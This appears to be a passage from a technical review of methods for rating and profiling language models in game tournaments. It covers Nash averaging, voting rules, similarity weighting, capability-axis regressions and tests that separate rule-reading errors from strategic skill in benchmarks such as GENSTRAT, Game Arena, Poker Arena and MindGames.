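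Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time. The log-odds are 4.6 for every favourite, and all three models should have the same rating. Now someone enters a second copy of C:

| Model | Plain average of log-odds | Share of the Nash mixture | Nash average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.15 | 1/3 | 0 |
| B | +1.15 | 1/3 | 0 |
| C, first copy | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| C, second copy | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |

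Under the plain average, B appears to be the best model only because it beats both copies of C. Nash averaging splits C's share between the copies, so all the ratings stay equal.

The method can discard a lot of information. If one model does better than even against every other, the mixture consists of that model alone, and the rest are rated only on their results against it. In Game Arena that model would probably be Gemini 4 Carbon, which has played the fewest episodes of all 39 models, and the thousands of results among the others would not affect the ratings.

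Small changes in the data can also cause large jumps in the ratings. Suppose A beats B 82% of the time, B beats C 82% of the time, and A and C are almost level. If C has the slightest edge over A, the three form a cycle and all are rated zero. If A has the slightest edge, the mixture consists of A alone. B's rating then falls to −1.5 while C's stays close to zero, so B ranks well below C despite beating it 82% of the time.

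Balduzzi and colleagues also apply the idea to games, where one manager chooses the mixture of games that is hardest for the players. When they rated 20 players, including a human baseline, on 54 Atari games, the human tied for first place. That result depends on a mixture that gives many games no weight. The organisers also can no longer decide which games matter. Lanctot and colleagues add that scores from different games must be on the same scale and that the ratings can depend heavily on which players take part.

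### Games as voters

Lanctot and colleagues propose treating each game as a voter that ranks the models. Only the models' order within each game counts, so nobody has to convert chips, boxes and bargaining points to a common unit.

They recommend a voting rule called maximal lotteries. For each pair of models, the rule takes the number of games in which the first ranks above the second and subtracts the number in which it ranks below. These differences are the payoffs in a contest between two managers who each pick a model, as in Nash averaging. The winners are the models in the equilibrium mixture, and removing them and repeating the process gives a full ranking. If three models form a cycle, they share a place.

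This rule has three useful properties. A model that beats each other model in most games always comes first. Adding near-copies of a model doesn't change the result. And if two separate sets of games produce the same winner, combining them does too. No rule that always picks a single winner can have both the first and third properties, which is why maximal lotteries allow a mixture of models.

The main drawback of a vote is that it doesn't account for the size of a lead. A model that finishes just ahead of another in six games and far behind in four wins the comparison 6–4. With only ten games, one lucky result between close models can turn that into a tie. With GENSTRAT's 50 games, each result would matter less, but many of its rankings within a game depend on few matches, especially for the September models.

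Voting doesn't solve the problem of similar games either. Lanctot and colleagues let copies of a game count separately, because organisers may want to give an important game more votes. Five similar board games would still count as five votes.

### Weighting games by similarity

Another approach gives less weight to games that resemble others in the suite. Kaisers, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Ratings*, developed a method for this using test questions instead of games. A language model turns each question into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that questions with similar meanings have similar lists. If V is the table of all these vectors, the weight of question i is proportional to

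vᵢᵀ (VᵀV + γI)⁻¹ vᵢ

The matrix VᵀV records how many questions point in each direction. Its inverse makes the weight smaller in directions with many questions and larger in directions with few. The constant γ, unrelated to the strengths in the Bradley–Terry model, controls how strong the correction is.

Their toy example has three unrelated questions. A specialist scores 0, 0 and 1, and a generalist scores 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, so the generalist leads 0.57 to 0.33 on average. If the test includes the third question three times, the specialist leads 0.60 to 0.38 on the plain average. Setting γ to zero gives the three copies the combined weight of one question, which restores the original averages. Setting γ to 1 corrects only part of the distortion, because the copies together count 1.5 times as much as either of the other questions. A very large γ gives the same ranking as the plain average.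 But a γ close to zero gives great weight to rare questions, which amplifies any noise in their scores.

*Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) starts from requirements that fair weights should meet when some tasks are near-copies of each other. The weights need only a distance between tasks, but they are hard to calculate exactly, so the paper approximates them by random sampling.

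Plomecka and colleagues mention this kind of weighting as a possible improvement to Game Arena. Someone would first have to decide what makes two games similar. Comparing the text of the rules would work poorly for GENSTRAT, whose rulebooks reuse the same sentences even when the games play differently. Expert ratings would also be misleading, because they would make chess and Lines of Action look nearly identical. The method would then reduce the weight of both, even though models rank quite differently at the two games.

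## Reading capability profiles from the axes

Two models can have the same rating but do well in different games. A capability profile shows where a model does better or worse than its average by relating its results to what each game requires. GENSTRAT, Game Arena and a benchmark called Poker Arena each use a different method.

### From strengths to slopes

Shadarevian and colleagues first estimate every model's strength in each of the 50 games separately. Then, for each model, they fit

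strength in game g = β₀ + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + β₃z₃ + β₄z₄ + β₅z₅ + error

The z values are the game's scores on the five axes, rescaled so that each axis has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the 50 games. β₀ is the model's average strength. Each of the other five numbers is a slope, the predicted change in strength, in chips per game, when a game is one standard deviation higher on its axis and the same on the other four.

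Suppose three games differ only in temporal contingency, with scores of −1, 0 and +1, and a model's strengths in them are +0.2, +0.5 and +0.8. Its average strength is 0.5 and its temporal slope is +0.3. These are the real slopes:

| Model | State space | Temporal | Opponent | Precision | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +0.28 | +0.37 | +0.24 | −0.14 | −0.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.06 | +0.37 | +0.01 | −0.07 | −0.06 |
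| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.28 | +0.07 | 0.00 | +0.02 | +0.14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.10 | +0.14 | −0.10 | −0.04 | +0.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.15 | +0.18 | +0.07 | −0.07 | +0.02 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | +0.01 | +0.23 | −0.04 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.04 | −0.01 | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.01 | −0.13 | −0.06 | +0.07 | +0.19 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.08 |
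| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.14 | −0.21 | +0.04 | +0.08 | +0.04 |
| Qwen 3.5 | −0.22 | −0.32 | −0.03 | −0.06 | +0.07 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.51 | −0.63 | −0.07 | +0.01 | −0.27 |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have almost the same overall strength (+0.64 and +0.63). Based on the slopes, GPT-5.4 should lead by about 0.3 chips in a game one standard deviation above average on temporal contingency, while Gemini 3.8 Flash should lead by about 0.2 chips in a game equally far above average on state space. Gemma 4 31B is slightly weaker than Gemini 2.5 Pro overall, but its slope on information is 0.25 higher, enough to reverse their order in games where a player's own cards matter more than usual.

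The slopes, like the ratings, are relative. The twelve models' strengths in each game add up to zero, so their slopes on each axis do too, apart from rounding. Llama's temporal slope of −0.63 therefore raises the other eleven by an average of 0.06. A model with a slope of +0.06 may play temporally contingent games no better than other games, and its slope may be positive only because Llama does worse in them.

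### Correcting for sixty tests

Twelve models and five axes give 60 slopes. If none of them were real and the researchers tested each at the usual 5% level, they would still expect three false positives. Shadarevian and colleagues therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction:

1. Sort the 60 p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the first with 0.05 × 1/60, the second with 0.05 × 2/60, and so on.
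3. Find the last p-value that is below its threshold, and accept it and all the smaller ones.

Eleven slopes pass the correction, so the eleventh-smallest p-value must be below about 0.009. The correction is designed to limit the average share of false positives among accepted slopes to 5%, or about half a slope out of eleven. Six of the eleven are on temporal contingency, so half the models have a clear slope on that axis. The other five are on the remaining four axes.

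Like the rating intervals, the p-values don't account for the choice of games, so a different set of 50 games could give somewhat different slopes. The result still holds when opponent dependence is measured over whole strategies instead of single decisions. Eight slopes are then significant, five on temporal contingency and none on opponent dependence.

Shadarevian and colleagues also added rulebook length to the regression. All eleven slopes kept their sign, and no temporal slope moved by more than 0.09 chips. But Llama's slope on state space shrank from −0.51 to −0.20, which suggests that some of its trouble with large games comes from their long rulebooks. Qwen's slope steepened from about −0.2 to −0.57. Rulebook length and state space are so closely correlated that 50 games can't separate their effects well for a single model.

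### Game Arena's profile

Plomecka and colleagues have only ten games, too few for a regression on their six constructs. They use the expert ratings as weights instead:

1. Estimate every model's rating in each game.
2. Convert the ratings into expected chances of beating each other model, subtract 0.5, and average over opponents. A model that is level with the field gets 0.
3. Multiply this margin by the experts' rating of the game on a construct, such as 4.93 for chess on planning.
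4. Average over the games the model has played.
5. Rescale each construct so that the lowest of the 39 models scores 0 and the highest scores 1.

Suppose a model has played only chess and poker, with margins of +0.2 and −0.1. Experts rated the two games 4.93 and 2.93 on planning, so the model's planning score before rescaling is (0.2 × 4.93 − 0.1 × 2.93) / 2, or 0.35. They rated the games 0.67 and 4.07 on social reasoning, so its social score is (0.2 × 0.67 − 0.1 × 4.07) / 2, or −0.14.

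Because of the last step, a score of 0 means only that a model is the lowest in the pool, and adding a strong model can lower every other model's score. Plomecka and colleagues warn against reading the scores as absolute measures of ability.

The first step also weights the games unequally. It uses a separate fit that pulls ratings strongly towards zero. The rating spans range from 0.6 to 9.9 Elo points across games, compared with 317 to 1,648 on the single-game leaderboards. Rescaling restores the overall size but not the balance between games. Before the expert ratings are included, the game with the widest span counts about 16 times as much as the one with the narrowest. With the leaderboard ratings, the ratio would be about five.

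Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have nearly equal ratings in the first release but contrasting profiles. Opus 5 scores higher on planning, tactics and spatial reasoning, and Sol scores higher on belief, social reasoning and language. Their direct matches mostly fit these profiles. Opus 5 won 54, drew 1 and lost 13 across the four classic board games other than chess, while Sol won at poker and won 8, drew 12 and lost 2 at Bargaining.

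But Sol won all eight of their chess games, and experts rated chess higher on planning than any other game in the suite. The language comparison is even weaker because Opus 5 has no Word Association results in the current release. Its language score comes from Bargaining, poker and chess, which experts rated 1.14, 0.80 and 0.13 on language.

Differences in effort may explain part of the contrast. Opus 5 wrote 1.7 to 2.9 times as many reasoning tokens per turn as Sol in the four board games it won, and Sol wrote about twice as many as Opus 5 in poker and Bargaining. Effort doesn't explain everything, since Opus 5 also wrote three times as many tokens in the Coin Game, where the two models finished level.

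An average over several games can also hide a complete failure in one. Gemini 4 Carbon came last at Dots and Boxes, which experts rated 4.00 on planning, tactics and spatial reasoning, yet it scores near the top on all six constructs because it does so well in other games. Since the constructs overlap, its high planning, tactical and spatial scores are not three separate findings.

### Nine scores for one game

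A profile can also describe how a model plays a single game. Singla, Garg and Singh (2026), in *Poker Arena*, seated seven models at one table for 1,000 hands of no-limit Texas Hold'em, in 50 sessions of 20 hands. Unlike in GENSTRAT, models could keep notes on their opponents during a session. Each model received nine scores between 0 and 1:

| Axis | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Bet sizing | Bets similar in size to those a poker-solving program recommends |
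| Bluffing | Deliberate, well-timed bets with weak hands that make opponents fold |
| Opponent reading | Playing differently against different opponents and describing their habits |
| Composure | Keeping the same style after a bad loss |
| Adaptability | Changing style over time as results improve |
| Prediction accuracy | Correct statements about the hand and its chances |
| Strategic mixing | Varied actions in similar situations |
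| Factual accuracy | Correct statements about cards and odds |
| Positional awareness | Playing more hands from seats that act later |

Five scores come from the record of actions, and two come from comparing statements in the model's reasoning with the facts. The scores for bluffing and opponent reading also use language models as judges.

The scores and the chips gave different rankings. Claude Opus 4.6 won 15,730 chips, about four times as many as Grok 4 in second place, but ranked fifth on the average of the nine scores, where Grok 4 ranked first. The rank correlation between the two orders was 0.57, which could easily be chance with seven models (p = 0.18).

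Singla and colleagues conclude that a single ranking misrepresents the models. But the results are equally consistent with an equal-weighted average of these nine scores not measuring what wins at poker. The averages were also close, with Grok first at 0.61 and Claude fifth at 0.58.

Some of the scores are also weaker evidence of a skill than their names suggest. Grok's leading score for bluffing, 0.83, is based on six bluffs, but the researchers require 20 for full confidence. The strategic mixing score groups decisions by betting round and seat but ignores the cards. A player who always folds the worst 60% of hands and always raises the rest never chooses at random, yet would score 0.4, which is within the range that Singla and colleagues give for game-theoretic play.

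### How many abilities the results show

A profile with five or nine numbers suggests five or nine abilities. Shadarevian and colleagues tested whether the data support this, first measuring how much the choice of game matters. They split the variance of the 600 strengths (12 models in 50 games) into two parts. The main effect is the variance of the models' averages, and the interaction is the variance that remains after subtracting each model's average. The interaction would be zero if the gap between any two models were the same in every game.

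| | Main effect | Interaction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve models | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.34 (0.20 to 0.54) |
| Without Llama | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.65 (0.14 to 1.31) |

These figures exclude estimation noise, which made up nearly half of the interaction for the full set. Overall strength matters most when models differ as much as Llama does from the rest. Among the other eleven, a model's strength varies from game to game almost as much as average strength varies from model to model. So an overall rating is a much less reliable guide to which of them will win a particular game, though the interval for the ratio of these two variations is very wide.

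Next, the researchers looked for patterns within the interaction. They rescaled each model's 50 strengths to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then used factor analysis to find the single pattern across games that accounts for the most variance in the rescaled table. This first factor accounts for 38%.

Noise alone can produce a large first factor. Several models met only one opponent in some games, so their estimates move together with that opponent's luck. To allow for this, Shadarevian and colleagues simulated 300 tables with realistic noise and no common pattern. Only 5% of these had a first factor above 33%, and the observed 38% has a p-value of 0.003. A second factor accounts for 16%, which noise could explain (p = 0.19). The conclusion is the same without Llama, and for the nine spring models alone.

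The factor is closely related to temporal contingency (rank correlation 0.73) and state space (0.65). In games that score high on it, strong models gain and weak models lose. This could happen even if the models differed in only one ability. Suppose three models have skills of +1, 0 and −1, and each point of skill is worth one chip in a simple game and three in a complicated one. Their strengths are then +1, 0 and −1 in the simple game and +3, 0 and −3 in the complicated one. The best model has a positive slope on complexity and the worst has a negative one, although neither has a special talent for complicated games.

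The real temporal slopes look much like this. Ranking the models by temporal slope gives an order that has a rank correlation of about 0.9 with the overall ranking, so GPT-5.4's slope of +0.37 mostly reflects its general strength and the way temporally contingent games magnify differences. Departures from the overall ranking would be better evidence of a specific talent. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 has the third-highest temporal slope but is tied for fifth overall. However, it is one of the September models, whose slopes are the least certain.

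Individual decisions also suggest that models differ in general strength. On 25,489 prompts that at least two models answered, pairs of models with similar strength chose the same action more often than other pairs did. Models from the same company agreed no more often than models from different companies.

There may still be more than one ability. After removing the first factor, Shadarevian and colleagues found no significant correlation between any of the 66 pairs of models, but they note that the test has limited power with 50 games. The games also all come from one family, which leaves out negotiation and teamwork, where a second ability might be easier to detect.

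### Jumps between similar games

Slopes are useful for predicting how a model will do in a new game only if it performs similarly in games with similar axis scores. Shadarevian and colleagues measure departures from this with what they call local jaggedness. For each model, they fit a smooth surface over the five axes that can bend, unlike the straight lines of the profile regression. They predict the model's strength in each game from the other 49 and record the error. Jaggedness is

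J = √(variance of the errors − average variance due to noise)

or zero if the noise is larger. The unit is the standard deviation of a game's payoff when both players move at random. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.20 and noise accounts for 0.16, for instance, J is √(0.0400 − 0.0256), or 0.12.

Llama is the most jagged model at 0.35, followed by Qwen 3.5 at 0.17. In a game with a standard deviation of five chips, Llama's strength would typically differ by 1.75 chips from what we would expect based on similar games. The other ten models score between 0.00 and 0.12, and the method can't reliably distinguish them because its resolution is about 0.1, by the researchers' estimate. When they split each game's deals at random and measured jaggedness in both halves, the two rankings of the nine spring models had a rank correlation of only 0.57, though Llama and Qwen came first and second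 in both.

They also tested the formula on artificial data. It correctly returned 0.20 for independent jumps of that size and 0.03 for a model that didn't vary. But it gave 0.11 for a model whose strength followed a smooth curve along the temporal axis, because the fitted surface removed only part of the curve. GPT-5.4's score of 0.12 could therefore come from a smooth trend.

A low score doesn't mean that the axes explain a model well. DeepSeek V3.1 scores only 0.05 because its performance varies little from game to game, and its surface predicts new games slightly worse than its plain average does. A high score can have an ordinary cause, such as a kind of auction that a model handles badly and that none of the five axes describes.

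### Do harder games separate models more?

Shadarevian and colleagues combine the five axes into one complexity score. The gap between the best and worst models is 3.3 chips over all 50 games and 5.6 over the eight games with the highest complexity scores. If this holds generally, harder games can keep separating models after easy ones saturate.

Some of the increase comes from larger stakes, so the ratio depends on the unit:

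| Unit | Gap in the eight hardest games, relative to all 50 |
|---|---|
| Chips | 1.69 |
| Standard deviation of payoffs in random play | 1.35 (1.23 to 1.50) |
| Standard deviation of margins in the tournament | 1.12 (1.01 to 1.25) |

The second row suggests that stakes account for about half of the extra gap. The third unit is the strictest, and probably too strict. Match margins vary more when models differ more in skill, so dividing by that variation removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

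Llama's collapse explains only part of the wider gap on the hardest eight games. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Qwen 3.5 also grows, from 1.18 chips over all the games to 2.50 over those eight. The top six models are still hard to rank on the hardest games because their intervals overlap.

The larger problem is that the composite is circular. To build it, the researchers calculated how each model's strength changes along each axis, then found the combination of axes on which the models differ most. The weights are +0.35 for temporal contingency, +0.29 for state space, +0.09 for information, −0.07 for opponent dependence and −0.19 for precision. A game thus counts as complex if it has the features that separate these twelve models, so it is not surprising that their strengths differ widely in the most complex games.

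Llama strongly influences the weights, since it alone accounts for about 40% of the variation in the temporal slopes listed above and half of the variation in the state-space slopes. The negative weights also lower a game's score when its mistakes have worse consequences, so the score does not measure complexity in the everyday sense.

To check for circularity, Shadarevian and colleagues learned the weights from a random half of the games and used them to pick the four hardest games in the other half, then did the same with the halves swapped. Over 20 random splits, the eight games chosen this way had an average gap of 5.2 chips, almost as large as the original 5.6. The eight games with the highest temporal contingency also had an average gap of 5.2 chips. The gap rises from 1.8 chips in the lowest third of games on that axis to 3.0 in the middle third and 5.0 in the highest.

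These checks make it unlikely that circularity produced most of the effect, but some circularity remains because the researchers chose the axes after seeing most of the results. If games are ranked by a plain average of the five axes, with no learned weights, the gap in the eight hardest games widens only to 3.85 chips. The held-out check also uses chips, so it doesn't correct for stakes. If the two corrections simply combined, the ratio would be about 1.25. Harder games probably separate these models more, but by much less than 1.7 times.

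### Does reasoning match the game?

If the axes describe real demands, a model should benefit from planning in games high on temporal contingency and from reasoning about its cards in games high on information. Shadarevian and colleagues looked for this pattern in the 9,778 moves whose written reasoning Gemini 3 Flash had graded. The model was given the rulebook, the prompt and the full response. It scored three kinds of reasoning and did not judge whether the move was good.

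| Reasoning about | Score of 0 | Score of 3 | Matching axis | Extra chips per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The opponent | Ignores the opponent | Considers what the opponent expects | Opponent dependence | +0.08 (standard error 0.21) |
| The player's own hand | Doesn't use the hand as evidence | Combines private facts and works out the chances | Information | +0.59 (0.20) |
| Later play | Considers only the current move | Weighs two or more "if this, then that" branches | Temporal contingency | +0.69 (0.18) |

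The last column compares the third of games that score highest on the matching axis with the third that score lowest. Only reasoning about the opponent has no clear link with results, perhaps because a single deal against a stranger gives little to reason about.

Models hardly adjust their reasoning to the game, however. Planning scores were no higher in games with more temporal contingency and slightly lower in games with larger state spaces. Only reasoning about the opponent increased with its matching axis, by 0.04 points per standard deviation.

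The result held for all four judges, drawn from the Gemini, Claude and GPT families, that scored the same 869 traces. In each judge's scores, reasoning about the hand and about later play correlated with better results in the matching games, but reasoning about the opponent did not. Judges from different families agreed as closely as judges from the same family.

But agreement among judges doesn't show that the reasoning caused the better results. Suppose a model is dealt an excellent hand in a game that depends heavily on the cards. It writes that it will probably win, which earns a high score for reasoning about its hand, and then wins six chips. With a mediocre hand, it writes less and breaks even. The score would predict the chips even if the written reasoning had no effect on the move. The regression compares each model with itself, so strong models writing more doesn't bias the result,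 but it can't remove differences between situations. The text may also be an incomplete record of how the model reached its decision.

An experiment can show causation. Shadarevian and colleagues ran four models with low and high thinking budgets, which control how much reasoning a model does before it answers. Both versions faced the same opponents on identical deals:

| Model | Gain from the high budget, in chips per game | 95% interval | Pairs |
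|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.53 | +0.40 to +0.60 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.37 | −0.31 to +1.21 | 104 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.19 | 0.00 to +0.36 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.06 | −1.83 to +2.00 | 32 |

All four gains are positive, which would happen by luck one time in sixteen. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain is statistically significant, and it comes from three games. The researchers calculated the intervals by resampling games, and three games allow only ten different samples, so Gemini's interval is probably too narrow.

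Gains of this size would matter for the leaderboard, where the top six models are within 0.27 chips of each other. A rating therefore describes a model at a particular thinking budget. The experiment doesn't show which kind of reasoning helped, because a larger budget allows more of every kind. Testing whether the kinds of reasoning match the axes would require checking if extra thinking helps more in temporally contingent games, and 260 pairs are too few for that.

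## Separating rule-reading from strategic skill

Suppose Kuhn poker had one more line at the bottom of its rulebook, making the King the lowest card. A model holds the King, faces a bet and calls. It loses two chips, one more than if it had folded. There are at least four possible explanations:

- Misreading: the model overlooked the extra line and thought it had the best card.
- Lost state: it thought nobody had bet yet and tried to bluff. Answering a bet with a bet is a call.
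- Unusable reply: it decided to fold but garbled its answer, and the engine picked an action at random.
- Poor strategy: it understood the rules and the position, but didn't see that the worst card loses to anything the opponent could hold.

The engine records the same call and the same loss in all four cases. A clearer rulebook might prevent the first mistake, a reminder of the position the second, and a more forgiving parser the third, but none of these would help with the fourth.

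### When reading is part of the skill

Whether misreading is a confound depends on what the rating is for. A score that combines rule-reading and strategic skill suits a company that wants a model to bid in many unfamiliar auctions, each with its own terms. A company that runs the same auction every day can rewrite its instructions until the model understands them, so a rating lowered by misreading would underestimate how well the model would bid there.

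Researchers who build capability profiles are in a similar position to the second company. A model's slope on state space is supposed to show how well it copes with a larger variety of situations. If the slope is negative because games with more situations have longer rulebooks, the profile will show a weakness in handling variety when the model actually struggles with long rules.

GENSTRAT's assembled rulebooks are also hard to read because they are repetitive and full of nested conditions. The rules of a real market can be just as long, but the people who write them usually try to make them readable. A model that struggles with GENSTRAT's rulebooks might do better with equally long rules written by people.

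### Long rulebooks and large games

GENSTRAT's rulebooks range from very roughly 1,400 to 6,500 words, and the longer ones tend to belong to the larger games. When Shadarevian and colleagues added the logarithm of rulebook length to their profile regression, it had a significant effect for only two of the twelve models, in opposite directions:

| | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| State-space slope, ignoring length | −0.51 | −0.23 |
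| State-space slope, controlling for length | −0.20 | −0.57 |
| Slope on length | −0.41 | +0.46 |

All the slopes are in chips per game for each standard deviation. The rows are connected by a simple formula:

slope ignoring length = slope controlling for length + 0.75 × slope on length

The figures in the table imply that a game one standard deviation higher on state space has a rulebook about 0.75 standard deviations longer, with the other axes held constant. For Llama, this gives −0.20 − 0.31 = −0.51. The −0.31 is associated with rulebook length and makes up about 60% of Llama's apparent trouble with large games.

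The regression implies that Llama does worse when the rulebook is longer, but this isn't clear evidence that it reads poorly. The same regression implies that Qwen does better with longer rulebooks, and there is no obvious reason why extra reading should help it. Length is more likely a proxy for other features of the games. Longer rulebooks describe more phases and options, and some of these may suit Qwen for reasons that the five axes don't capture. Llama's slope could also reflect features that tend to accompany longer rulebooks.

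More games from the same generator would make these estimates more precise, but large games would still have long rulebooks. To measure the effect of rulebook length alone, researchers have to change the text while keeping the game the same.

### What a menu of legal actions hides

GENSTRAT's prompts list the legal actions, which makes the rules less demanding to read but also hides misunderstandings. A player who picks blindly from the list will never make an illegal move, and the engine corrects any bet that is too high. The low rate of unreadable replies therefore shows that the models can follow the answer format, but not that they understand the game.

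Removing the menu would reveal more of these errors. Peper, Gandra and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Rules Oracles*, cite earlier findings that even strong models propose invalid moves in chess when no program limits their choices. But organisers would then have to set a penalty for illegal moves, which can affect the ranking. A compromise is to ask the model to list its legal actions, record the answer, and then show it the menu. The match would continue as usual, and the researchers would learn how often the model was wrong about its options.

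### Winning through other players' errors

MindGames, a competition at the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference, shows how much the treatment of illegal moves can matter. Teams entered 944 agents, most of them language models with added software or training. Wang, Thöni and colleagues (2026), in *MINDGAMES*, analysed the errors in the final stage:

| Game | What players do | After an invalid action | Games with an error |
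|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma | Three players talk, then secretly cooperate with or betray each other | The engine plays "cooperate" | 0% |
| Colonel Blotto | Two players secretly divide troops among three battlefields | One retry, then the game ends | 8.5% |
| Codenames | Teams give and interpret one-word clues | An illegal clue ends the game | 38.6% |
| Secret Mafia | Six players try to identify or protect two secret killers | One retry, then a forfeit; the engine corrects some errors silently | 50.3% |

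The Prisoner's Dilemma engine turned invalid replies into cooperation, so the zero for that game doesn't mean that every agent gave valid replies.

In Codenames, agents could gain a lot just by following the rules. Of the 69 games played by the agent from the team In2AI, 4 ended because of its own illegal clues and 34 because of its opponents'. If an illegal clue always loses the game, an agent with this record would win 72% of its games even if it only broke even in the 31 games without errors. For the agent STARS, which ended 17 games itself and saw opponents end 24, the same calculation gives 55%. Two agents that were equally good at giving and interpreting clues could thus have win rates 17 percentage points apart. RLGaming's agent had a record similar to In2AI's and would also win 72%. The Codenames ratings were 28.2 for RLGaming, 26.6 for In2AI and 23.5 for STARS, so the agent that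 made the most errors had the lowest rating. With only three agents, this could be a coincidence.

The effect was stronger in Secret Mafia. The top-ranked agent made an error in only 4 of its 130 games, but another player made one in 129 of them. Fatal errors by opponents ended 61 of the games. Games that ended this way lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with 8 to 12 for a normal game, so players had little time to deceive or expose each other. Wang and colleagues call this an error-survival confound and conclude that the Mafia ranking mainly reflects how well agents survived other agents' failures.

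Some errors came from losing track of the game. In 45 cases, a player tried to protect someone who was already out. In other errors, the agent broke a rule it may well have known, for example by giving a Codenames clue that reveals a hidden word. Several of the stronger entries used a program to check each move before sending it, which can raise an agent's rating without improving its strategy.

Wang and colleagues suggest treating a high rank as evidence of robustness to others' failures, not of strategic skill, if more than about 30% of games contain an error and games cut short by one typically end before half their normal length. Fewer than 0.3% of GENSTRAT's matches contain an unreadable reply, far below that threshold. But the test only counts errors that an engine can detect, so it misses cases where a model misreads how hands score and then makes a legal bet.

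### Asking about the rules

The most direct way to find misreadings is to ask questions. LudoBench, the benchmark in *LLMs as Rules Oracles*, has 638 questions about five published board games, including *Catan* and *Carcassonne*. Their rulebooks range from 4 pages to 44. Each question comes with a picture of a game in progress. Peper and colleagues tested nine models and compared them with hobbyist players who could consult the rulebook:

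| Type of question | Example | Models' average | Hobbyists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | How many crowns are in the picture? | 63% | 97% |
| Rules | How many points is this kingdom worth? | 36% | 89% |
| Short-term planning | Which new tile would add the most points? | 8% | 82% |

The newest of these models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, are about a year old, so current models may do much better. Many of the mistakes came from misreading the pictures, so the scores don't apply directly to text-based tournaments. But the drop in accuracy from one row to the next is still informative. A planning question requires the player to see the position, know the rules and compare several moves, so a wrong answer doesn't show which step failed.

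To find out, Peper and colleagues examined GPT-4o's answers to 30 rules questions about *Pax Renaissance*, the most complicated of the five games. They checked whether it had identified the relevant rule and whether its final answer was correct:

| Rulebook | Found the rule, right answer | Found the rule, wrong answer | Missed the rule, right answer | Missed the rule, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
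| None | 1 | 5 | 3 | 21 |
| Text | 14 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Page images | 15 | 12 | 0 | 3 |

Finding the right rule does not guarantee that a model will apply it correctly. With the text rulebook, GPT-4o answered 14 questions wrongly, and in 8 of these cases it had found the right rule. In one, it knew to count the blue pieces on the map but counted four when there were two. Page images helped it find more rules than plain text did, but not answer more questions correctly. GPT-4o also answered two questions correctly without finding the rule, which shows that a model can sometimes guess the right answer.

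Other mistakes came from failing to track changes in the game. In *Kingdomino*, one model planned where to put two tiles, then failed to account for the first when placing the second. In a tournament, this would look like poor planning, although the model may have compared its options sensibly using an outdated board.

A similar quiz for GENSTRAT could use text instead of pictures, and the engine could supply the answers. Here are some possible questions about seed 4643, the eight-card game described earlier:

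| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What does a hand of King, King and ten score? | 30, the lowest possible score for three cards |
| Alice opens with a bet of four chips and Bob calls. Is there a second round of betting? | No, because each has only three chips left |
| How many cards are left in the deck after both players draw between rounds? | None |
| Does Bob know whether Alice paid for a peek? | Only if the peek costs her a chip |

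None of these questions tests strategy, but a model that overlooked the penalty for Kings would answer 36 to the first.

GENSTRAT's rulebook checker has verified about 59 claims per game, and many of them could also be turned into questions. Asking all twelve models about every claim would take around 35,000 replies, less than a fifth of the roughly 194,000 moves in the tournament. If a model answered 90% of a game's 59 questions correctly, the standard error of its score would be about four percentage points. A model with that score could still have a serious misunderstanding of the game, because being wrong about a single rule for how hands score can ruin every bet. Results for questions about scoring, costs and what the opponent can see should therefore be reported separately.

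Researchers could also add each model's quiz scores to its profile regression. The regression compares a model with itself across games, so general ability wouldn't distort the result much. But quiz scores would probably fall as games get larger, which would bring back some of the problem with rulebook length.

### Checking answers during play

A model may answer a quiz about the rules correctly and still fail to apply one of them later in a game. An older benchmark, *GAMEBoT* (Lin, Roberts and colleagues, 2024), had 17 models play eight games. Before each move, the model had to answer two or three questions whose answers a program could check.

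One of the games was *Surround*, in which each player steers a growing line and loses by hitting a wall or either line. The model had to:

1. Read off the contents of the four neighbouring squares.
2. List the moves that are possible.
3. Judge whether those moves lead to a safe path of at least ten empty squares.

The first question tests whether the model knows the position, the second whether it knows which moves are legal, and the third whether it can look ahead. A model that fails only the third has a planning problem. But the main score averages the questions for each game, so it does not separate the three abilities. GPT-4o's average was 0.52 out of 1.

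Lin and colleagues report that a model's score on these questions predicted its overall match results well. Strong models tend to do better at both, so this doesn't prove that the answers led to better moves. The prompts also taught strategies from expert guides, so the scores partly measure how well a model follows advice.

Asking a model questions can also change the way it plays. Lin and colleagues found that working through the questions before moving improved play, and they gave reasoning models looser instructions because a strict sequence of steps could hold them back. Tournament organizers could avoid this by asking about a copy of the position in a separate conversation, so that the answers don't affect the match. The model might still read more carefully when asked a direct question than when choosing a move.

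Researchers can also trace the causes of damaging moves. They would first check whether the engine had replaced an unreadable reply, then compare the model's written reasoning with the actual position and with the rules. If the engine had not replaced the reply and the reasoning matched both, the mistake would probably be strategic. In games with a known equilibrium, they could start with the moves that have the highest regret.

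Seed 4968, the three-card game in which GPT-6 Astra lost so many chips by bluffing, shows how a model's reasoning can help distinguish a strategic mistake from a misread rule. DeepSeek V3.1 always called bets with the Queen. Shadarevian and colleagues found that, in its reasoning, it treated the bettor as equally likely to hold the Jack or the King, which would make calling profitable. It had read the rules correctly but didn't consider that players might bet more often with the King. In the tournament, nearly all bets came from players holding the King.

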